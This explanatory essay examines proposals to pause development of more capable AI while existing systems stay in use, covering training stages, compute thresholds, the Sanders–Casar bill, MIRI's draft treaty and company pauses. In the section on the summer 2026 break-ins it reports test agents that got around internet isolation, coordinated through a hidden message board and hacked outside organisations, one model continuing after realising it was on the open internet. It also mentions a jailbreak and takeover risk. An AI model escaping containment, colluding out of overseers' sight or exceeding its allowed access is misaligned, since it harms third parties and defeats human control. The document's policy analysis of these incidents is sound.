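# Pausing the development of more powerful AI while existing systems stay in use, and the comparison with bans on biological weapons and other dangerous technologies

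## What does building AI involve, and what would a pause stop?

An AI pause is a temporary or open-ended halt on building AI systems more capable than existing ones. In most versions, companies would stop making stronger models, but the public could keep using current ones such as ChatGPT. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this kind in Congress in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, though it could affect the next generation of models.

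A rule can halt training, which means stopping the computing runs and research that produce more capable models, or restrict deployment, which means limiting who may use a finished model, for what, and with which tools. The two are easily confused. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced some of both. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* led with the training, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with the releases.

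Calls for a pause go back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* quotes its central request, a halt of at least six months on "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The large labs carried on. By early 2026 some of their leaders had expressed conditional support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Sanders and Casar put forward their bill the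 same month. Two months later Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeated the call but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### From chips to updates

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency to monitor the most advanced AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". These stages matter for any pause because a halt on training and a limit on deployment apply at different ones.

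Building AI starts with chips. AI companies fill data centres with processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and they can use most of the same processors to train a model or to run one. Ordinary training halts and deployment restrictions don't limit the supply of chips or the construction of data centres, but some proposals do intervene at this stage. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation. Such a halt is blunt because it would limit the computing power available for running existing models as well as for training new ones.

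Pretraining is the long first training run, on general data. The model is a neural network, a large set of linked calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A program gives it text one fragment (a "token") at a time, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. A halt on training would have its greatest effect at this stage, while a restriction on deployment would not yet apply because there is no finished model to use.

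Anthropic paused only this stage when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued inside the company during the delay.

A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following requests, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, and then on tasks where a program scores its attempts and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This later stage also adds skill, in programming and mathematics for example, so the rules for a pause have to specify whether "training" includes it. If the pause covers only pretraining, companies can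 keep strengthening the models they already have. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover more than pretraining. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning (briefly training further for some purpose) a covered system during the pause.

Next, company staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do, including things they hope it can't, such as helping with a cyberattack. Testing doesn't change the model's weights, so a halt on training wouldn't stop it, and most people who want a pause also want more testing. But *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate on pausing among people who already thought AI dangerous, describes the view that a sufficiently advanced system shouldn't be built even for testing, because it could deceive its examiners or do harm from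 inside the test environment.

Companies often use a model internally before they sell it. During this internal deployment, using one model is part of building the next, because engineers have it write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, but it is a reason to consider internal use in any discussion of a pause.

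A halt on training runs does not by itself stop any of this in-house work. A deployment restriction stops it only if its drafters count a company's own use as deployment, and a rule about commercial release would not cover it. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and when it releases one. Mynavi News reports that the authorities could block any of the three. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has also set its own restriction and will wait 14 days before it lets a new advanced model help build successors, well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

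Most people first encounter a model when it is released publicly, through an app or through a connection that other software can call. Some developers also publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and the developer has no practical way to recall it. Deployment restrictions mostly apply at this stage. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the new agency had written its rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If a halt covered only training, a company could still release a strong model it had finished the week before, and to the public it would look as if AI had kept advancing. The House version of the bill would prevent this by barring the deployment of unreleased systems during the pause.

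Inference is running a finished model to get an answer or an action from it. When a user types a question, the computer passes it through the weights and produces a reply one token at a time. This doesn't change the weights, so a halt on training would not affect inference, and ChatGPT could stay available. A restriction on deployment could limit inference, for example by excluding some users or blocking the model's access to the open internet.

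Updates to existing systems are hard to classify as either use or development. Some leave the model's weights alone, such as new standing instructions, stricter filters on inputs and outputs, or a connection to a search engine. Others involve further training, which a halt that includes post-training would forbid even when the purpose is to make an existing model safer. Read literally, the House bill's ban on modifying covered systems would prohibit retraining a model to remove a dangerous habit. Drafters who want existing systems to stay in use have to decide what repairs to allow.

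### A trained model is a file

All this training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office in the House of Representatives, defines an AI model as a set of parameters, and that definition is nearly complete for engineering purposes. The numbers are stored in files, so an engineer can copy them to another machine, or leave them on a disk for a year, and load the same model again. Running it takes chips, electricity and some ordinary software, but no further training.

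An AI company can, at least in principle, stop building new systems and keep its existing ones in use. A factory that stops developing new cars must still make each car in its present line, whereas an AI company that stops training can serve another customer without making anything again. Building and using are easier to separate in the software than inside a company, where the same staff and much of the same hardware serve both purposes.

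### Measuring a training run

A law against training AI has to define which training it covers. The usual measure is FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4. A leading AI chip of that period, doing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need almost 1,600 years to do that many, while 10,000 of them working together would need about two months.

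Training and inference can be compared in the same unit. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations in total, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Running the finished model takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token it handles, so each question takes little computing compared with training, but the total grows with use. A training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as handling 3 × *D* tokens for users, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, serving users would have taken as much computing as the original training once the model had handled 30 trillion tokens.

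A compute threshold is a legal limit, set in FLOP, that determines which systems a law covers. Other provisions determine what people may do with those systems. The 2026 House bill generally treats a system as "advanced" if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. GPT-4, which the public began using in 2023, was trained with about twice that many, so the bill would cover it. GPT-4 could stay on the market, because during the pause the bill forbids training and modifying covered systems and deploying unreleased ones.

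Legislators like to base limits on training computation, measured in FLOP, because a regulator can calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the run before there is a model to test. But computation is only an input, and better methods get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Brookings asked in 2023 who would do the measuring, whether anyone could write a size limit without loopholes, and whether a moratorium would also cover research that makes powerful AI possible with less training. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises, predicted that labs would build models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently. A FLOP limit is harder to evade this way than a parameter limit, because training a smaller model for longer also raises the FLOP count, but it doesn't stop labs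 from using methods that need less computation.

### Four combinations

Building AI and using it can be allowed or banned separately, so there are four possible policies, each with a real or proposed example. President Donald Trump's stated position in September 2026 is at one extreme. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his remark to the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and notes that he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill is at the other extreme. It deals with superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks.

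| | Go on using existing systems | Stop or limit their use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Build more capable ones** | Trump's stated policy of encouraging AI | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build successors |
| **Don't build more capable ones** | The 2023 open letter's six-month halt on training beyond GPT-4 | The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, which forbids building or deploying it and provides for its destruction |

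The examples in the right-hand column fit less well than those in the left. Anthropic's wait limits one use of a finished model for two weeks and withdraws nothing from customers. The superintelligence ban would reach existing systems only if some of them met its definition. Withdrawing GPT-4 and everything stronger would be a fuller example of stopping both development and use. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised to find what he called a "non-trivial group" who wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4 on safety grounds.

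### Three tests of coherence

Here, "pause" means the lower left-hand cell, where building stops and use continues. Whether such a pause is coherent depends on three questions that need separate answers.

Supporters of this kind of pause believe that AI more capable than today's is too dangerous to build for now, and that today's AI is acceptable to use. These beliefs can both be true if the danger grows with capability. They are harder to reconcile if the case for the pause is based on harm that current systems already do.

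A pause may do little to reduce the danger it targets, even if its supporters' beliefs are consistent. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month halt might delay nothing. A halt on pretraining alone might also achieve little if post-training and internal use keep making models stronger.

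A pause may become harder to sustain over time because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. A ban that is easy to police in its first year may be hard to police in its tenth. Competitors who haven't paused add to the pressure. Amodei's objection that a pause is "infeasible" concerns this problem. He also calls a pause "undesirable", partly because it would delay the benefits of AI, and Brookings makes the same objection. A pause could be a coherent policy and still not be worth that delay.

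The history of other technologies is also most useful for judging whether a pause would last, though people who cite it disagree about what to conclude. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that a pause was impossible, citing the many countries that had built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that some arms treaties had worked and that fewer countries had the bomb than would have had it without those treaties. He also cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning. Monroe did persuade him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

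## Is it a contradiction to halt new AI and keep using what exists?

Halting new AI while people go on using the old would be a contradiction if every reason for the halt were also a reason to switch off existing systems. Supporters avoid this by tying the danger to capability. Their argument has three premises:

1. The harm they fear comes from AI systems above some level of capability.
2. Existing systems are below that level, or have hazards that people know about and can contain.
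3. Using existing systems doesn't push AI past that level.

If all three are true, a halt on building prevents the feared harm and continued use doesn't cause it.

### Does the danger rise with capability?

Many pause supporters worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems become good enough at hacking, planning and persuasion to resist the people who run them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He is referring to future systems, and expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal through many steps) that outperform the best humans at almost everything.

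The gap between those systems and today's may be short. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies to pause frontier algorithmic progress until their security and alignment are ready for more.

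It is hard to say where the dangerous level begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities depend partly on its "scaffolding", the software and hardware around the model, and on the computing power available to run it. The same model could be harmless in a chat window but dangerous when a well-funded team runs thousands of copies with internet access.

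People have also set the line too low before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that GPT-2 now looks primitive and did not destroy civilisation, and fairly asks for better evidence for the next round of warnings. But the case for a pause doesn't require an exact line. If danger rises with capability and nobody knows where it becomes intolerable, people at least have some experience with the present level.

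### The break-ins of summer 2026

Some of that experience is bad. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the tests measured the hacking ability of several models running with reduced safeguards. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, took part. The agents got around the controls isolating them from the internet and coordinated with one another without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

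OpenAI knew about part of this hazard beforehand and failed to contain it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, staff discovered in May that agents were using an internal software store to reach the internet and as a message board to communicate with one another. OpenAI cut off that access, but the agents kept finding ways onto the internet through June. When their activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know about the message board.

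OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to find these cases, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed at the time. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the test environments, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An older model continued its attack after it found evidence that it was on the open internet, while the most recent one stopped. MeriTalk (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, in which a misconfigured test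 gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model hacked another company.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case for supporters of a pause because the public can use it. On 1 September, OpenAI named it as the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as the company's most capable broad release so far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

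A pause starting now would leave Astra in use. Supporters who fear autonomous hacking of well-protected systems can't also say that existing AI is below the dangerous level. They have to rely on the other half of their second premise, that people know the hazards and can contain them.

They reply that the incidents call for limits on use as well as a halt. The models that broke in were running without the safeguards that companies normally put on public products. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI is judging its own failure, so its conclusion deserves some caution. In comments carried by PBS, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, suggested controlling what authority an AI system has, which of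 its actions need approval and how people keep it within its task.

These limits would have to cover companies' own tests and internal work, since the break-ins happened there. A law that restricted only customers would allow the same conditions again.

Limits on AI cyber tools can also hinder defenders, because much of the benefit and much of the danger come from the same skill, finding weaknesses. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber functions and, Axios reports, admitted that this would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences. In August OpenAI had argued that models like Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

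Anthropic later recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at "concerning rates". They took those harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. If the improvement is real, a newer model can be safer in some respects than the one it replaces, and a strict halt that didn't allow repairs could leave people using the worse-behaved one.

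### Does using AI make it more capable?

Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a million conversations make it no more capable. Engineers can still get better results from the same weights by improving the software around the model or using more computing power on each task. Companies could also raise capabilities by using models internally for AI research.

One fix is to restrict the use of AI models for AI research. Westover (2026) suggests several stopgaps in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay written with Nathan Sheffield for the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lawmakers could bar models made after January 2026 from AI research, or require a six-month wait before any new model is used for it. Customers could still use the same models for everything else. Whether use pushes AI past the dangerous level therefore depends largely on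 what the rules let companies do with their own models.

### Two decisions

Even if all three premises hold, a halt has a cost, because the next model would have brought benefits too. Continuing to use AI and building more of it are separate decisions, and each has its own test. Keep using existing systems if:

*yearly benefit > yearly expected harm*

Build the next model only if:

*added benefit > added expected harm*

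Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The figures in this example are invented. Existing systems bring $300 billion of benefit a year and cause $50 billion of everyday harm, such as fraud. The next model would add $200 billion of benefit a year. A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, so each 0.1% of yearly catastrophe risk adds $100 billion a year to the expected harm.

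| Illustrative decision | Yearly benefit ($bn) | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected harm ($bn) | Net ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep using existing systems | 300 | 0.1% | 50 + 100 = 150 | +150: keep using |
| Build the next model | 200 more | 0.3% more | 300 more | −100: don't build |
| Keep using, if existing systems are riskier | 300 | 0.4% | 50 + 400 = 450 | −150: stop using |
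| Keep using the riskier systems, with limits | 240 | 0.1% | 50 + 100 = 150 | +90: keep using |

With the figures in the first two rows, society should keep using existing AI and stop building the next model. Someone who treated "AI" as a single package would add +150 and −100, get +50, and approve of both, even though society would be $100 billion a year better off without the next model.

The third row changes only the risk from existing systems, and now their use should stop too. Existing systems bring $250 billion a year after everyday harm, so the break-even point is a yearly risk of 0.25%, or one in 400. In the last row, limits on use cost $60 billion in benefits but cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.1%, which makes the systems worth keeping. The response to the summer's break-ins relies on this arithmetic, which works only if the limits do cut the risk.

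The building test also leaves out the chance that a pause never ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. The main worry is that a pause would break the momentum of investment, which would be difficult to restart. Suppose losing advanced AI for good would cost $20 trillion and a year's pause had a 1% chance of causing that loss. The pause would then have an expected cost of $200 billion, more than the $100 billion it saves, so building would be the better choice. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected cost would be $20 billion and pausing would be better.

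Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause in AI development is unlikely to become permanent, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She also considers the stakes of regulating AI too much tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She and wolajacy both care about the long run, but they disagree about whether a society that stopped developing AI would start again.

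### Other places to draw the line

Some people would regulate uses of AI and leave training free. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that advocates want developers to be able to experiment without burdensome licences, and the Blaze Media columnist similarly wants safer systems without government limits on the pace of building. This position is consistent if the harm happens when somebody misuses a finished model, as with fraud. It fits the summer's break-ins badly, because they happened during developers' own tests and not at a customer's request. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that rules on use can still burden developers by making customers slower to adopt AI, and they would instead regulate the large AI companies themselves.

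Others would withdraw current models as well as halt new ones. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could force a withdrawal, though it acted for different reasons and did not halt training. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026).

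The cause was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Fable was supposed to refuse to help with hacking, but it would repair code on request, and its repairs could reveal where the flaws were. Zvi argues in *AI #173* that Anthropic could not close this gap without taking away much of Fable's ability to program. This favours withdrawal, since it suggests that some limits on use will always have gaps. But he also reports that two weaker models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws. To remove this ability from public use, a government would have had to withdraw those models too, and so give up far more of the benefit.

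In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball compares the June order to a ban on a cancer drug that saves millions of people and puts a handful in hospital. In terms of the first test above, his point is that evidence of harm justifies withdrawal only if the harm outweighs the benefit. People who think current systems carry a real risk of catastrophe can accept that test and still want those systems withdrawn.

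The Sanders–Casar bill could also reach some current systems. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary defines superintelligence to include any system that someone could easily modify to match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already on sale. The bill is milder on other frontier systems with dangerous abilities, and would have the new agency supervise the removal of those abilities.

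A third group would judge models one at a time. Amodei's proposals take this approach. He rejects a general pause partly because he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" (quoted in Common Dreams). Judging each model depends on risk evaluation, which Carlsmith (2026) describes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* as the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. He distinguishes this from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

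Westover and Sheffield believe that risk evaluation isn't good enough to do this job. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's, they criticise a system in which a company must produce a safety case, an argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, before deploying the model. Outside auditors would halt development if they found the argument unconvincing. Westover and Sheffield say nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to let development continue. They think dangerous work would probably go on with official approval.

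They also argue that even if a "magic box" could predict perfectly whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, blocking only the dangerous deployments would be a mistake. Thieves could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before its developer released anything. Rivals would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. Stopping may also be harder than expected, just as a driver who knows exactly where a cliff edge is should still brake early in case her brakes work less well than she expects.

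Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, because risk assessment would begin before training. The doubt about whether anyone can assess the risk still applies fully. Zvi shares that doubt for a more practical reason, which is that he can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Dean Ball raises a related problem with licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that a single licensing body would struggle to cover them all.

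The same doubt is also a problem for people who want a pause. If nobody can show that a dangerously capable model is safe, nobody can show that Astra is safe either. Supporters can answer that existing models have a track record. That record is good evidence about everyday harm, which happens often enough to count, but poor evidence about rare catastrophes. In the illustration above, use was worthwhile at a yearly risk of 0.1% but not at 0.4%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% in the first case and 99.6% in the second, so one such year is almost no evidence of which risk is the true one.

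Near misses are more informative. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin). The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

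## Where have proposals and actual pauses drawn the line?

Five prominent proposals since 2023 would halt some part of AI development. They would stop different activities and end on different conditions.

The oldest of these proposals is the open letter of March 2023, whose signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted every major developer to join the pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

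A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. They argue that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem before they build superintelligence.

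The other two are bills in Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders proposed in March 2026, would freeze the building of data centres. On 23 September he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has two rows in the table because it combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | What ends the halt |
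| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Use of all existing systems; training up to GPT-4's level | Time: at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | All other AI, including models stronger than today's | Broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
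| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Use of current AI; smaller training runs; specialised AI | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse, possibly after decades |
| Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Training and use in existing data centres | New laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment that expressly end the freeze |
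| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, temporary pause | Training or modifying advanced systems; deploying unreleased ones | Use of systems already released | A working federal agency with rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | AI outside the bill's definition | Nothing |

The Statement on Superintelligence would let companies keep building stronger models until they reached superintelligence, so it is not a pause in the ordinary sense. Such a ban works only if developers can tell before a training run that it won't produce superintelligence. If Christiano is right that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, the ban might forbid one of the next few models, but nobody could say which one.

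A pause of fixed length ends even if no one is ready, but a condition for ending a pause may never be met. Sanders would keep his freeze on data centres until Congress had passed laws on product approval, job losses, the sharing of AI wealth, electricity bills, the climate and union labour. If Congress couldn't agree on union labour, the freeze would continue even if AI had become safe. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could instead end too early. It would end once an agency had clear rules and a review process, even if nobody had yet found a way to make stronger models safe.

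### The freeze on data centres

Sanders's proposed freeze would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. He defines this as a site used to develop or run AI models at scale, or any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense electrical supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The definition covers server racks, so the freeze would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with faster ones.

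Sanders's bill would not close existing data centres or limit what their owners do there, so a company with enough chips could still train a more capable model. Sanders would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad.

### MIRI's limit is lower than some existing models

Scher and colleagues propose banning any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

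Several models already in use took more computation to train than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit. People could keep running these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

This is less contradictory than it looks, because the limit applies to computing, not ability. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that rate has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer in late 2026 could match GPT-4 with about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of the limit. A limit set at the amount of computing used for the largest existing models would therefore let new models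 go well beyond them in ability.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit that this is normally a bad idea, but argue that if governments controlled only the chips, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would ban. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Developers could still make specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

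The agreement is meant to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications", and its rules assume that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, or could substantially automate AI development, Scher and colleagues think governments would have to control its use too. They were writing in 2025, and METR's later findings about Anthropic suggest that models are now closer to automating AI development. A government adopting the agreement today might have to limit how AI companies use their own models, even if it did not restrict customers.

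Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt should end only after alignment researchers have had years of success and there is broad agreement that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the next systems cautiously. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They concede that a long halt would give up beneficial AI and the American lead.

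### Could the Sanders–Casar ban reach existing models?

The summary by Sanders and Casar counts a system as superintelligent if it matches humans across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Scher and colleagues use the term for AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, which is a much higher bar.

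The first of these tests depends heavily on which humans the regulator uses for comparison. Current chatbots write, translate, program and answer exam questions better than most adults, so the test could cover many of them if the comparison is with the average person, but fewer if it is with experts working on long projects. The part about easy modification extends the test to weaker systems, because a company can often raise a model's performance with some further training or better software around it.

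The summary has no exemption for models released before the law, so any existing model that met the definition would have to go.

Some of the sponsors' remarks favour a broad reading. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office published on 3 September, Casar said that the industry had already reached "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and then called for an immediate ban on systems too powerful to control. In the announcement, the bill would also ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

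Under this wording, older chatbots could probably stay in use, but the strongest models on sale might have to be withdrawn. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty", so a company unsure whether a model was allowed might withdraw it without waiting for a ruling. If Sanders and Casar want existing systems to stay in use, they could exempt models released before a certain date, or specify whose performance counts as human performance. An exemption by date would also protect any existing model that turned out to be dangerous.

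### OpenAI's pauses

While these proposals were pending, some companies halted parts of their own work. Support for slowing down had grown among their staff. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). That is a weaker request than a pause. In August Zvi observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the disagreement over pacing came from different expectations of how fast AI would otherwise advance.

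Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the 2023 open letter. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reports that he told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other labs. A few days later he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay fast, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

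By then, OpenAI had already paused some work. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*.

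OpenAI's customers kept everything they already had during the slowdown. On 3 September, 16 days after announcing it, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, Sanders' office complained that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to halt development if it outran their safeguards and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. The office evidently did not count OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training as a meaningful step.

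Later that month, OpenAI began a broader pause, stopping training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tools let a model browse the web or run code, so this pause restricted use as well as development. OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

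OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September measures as a pause in training and evaluation and does not mention withdrawing any public product. Customers therefore seem to have kept access to GPT-6 Astra but not received its successor.

It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. In its November statement, OpenAI refers to the pause in the past tense but gives no end date and does not say that training has resumed. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would restart training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so unless the company announces it.

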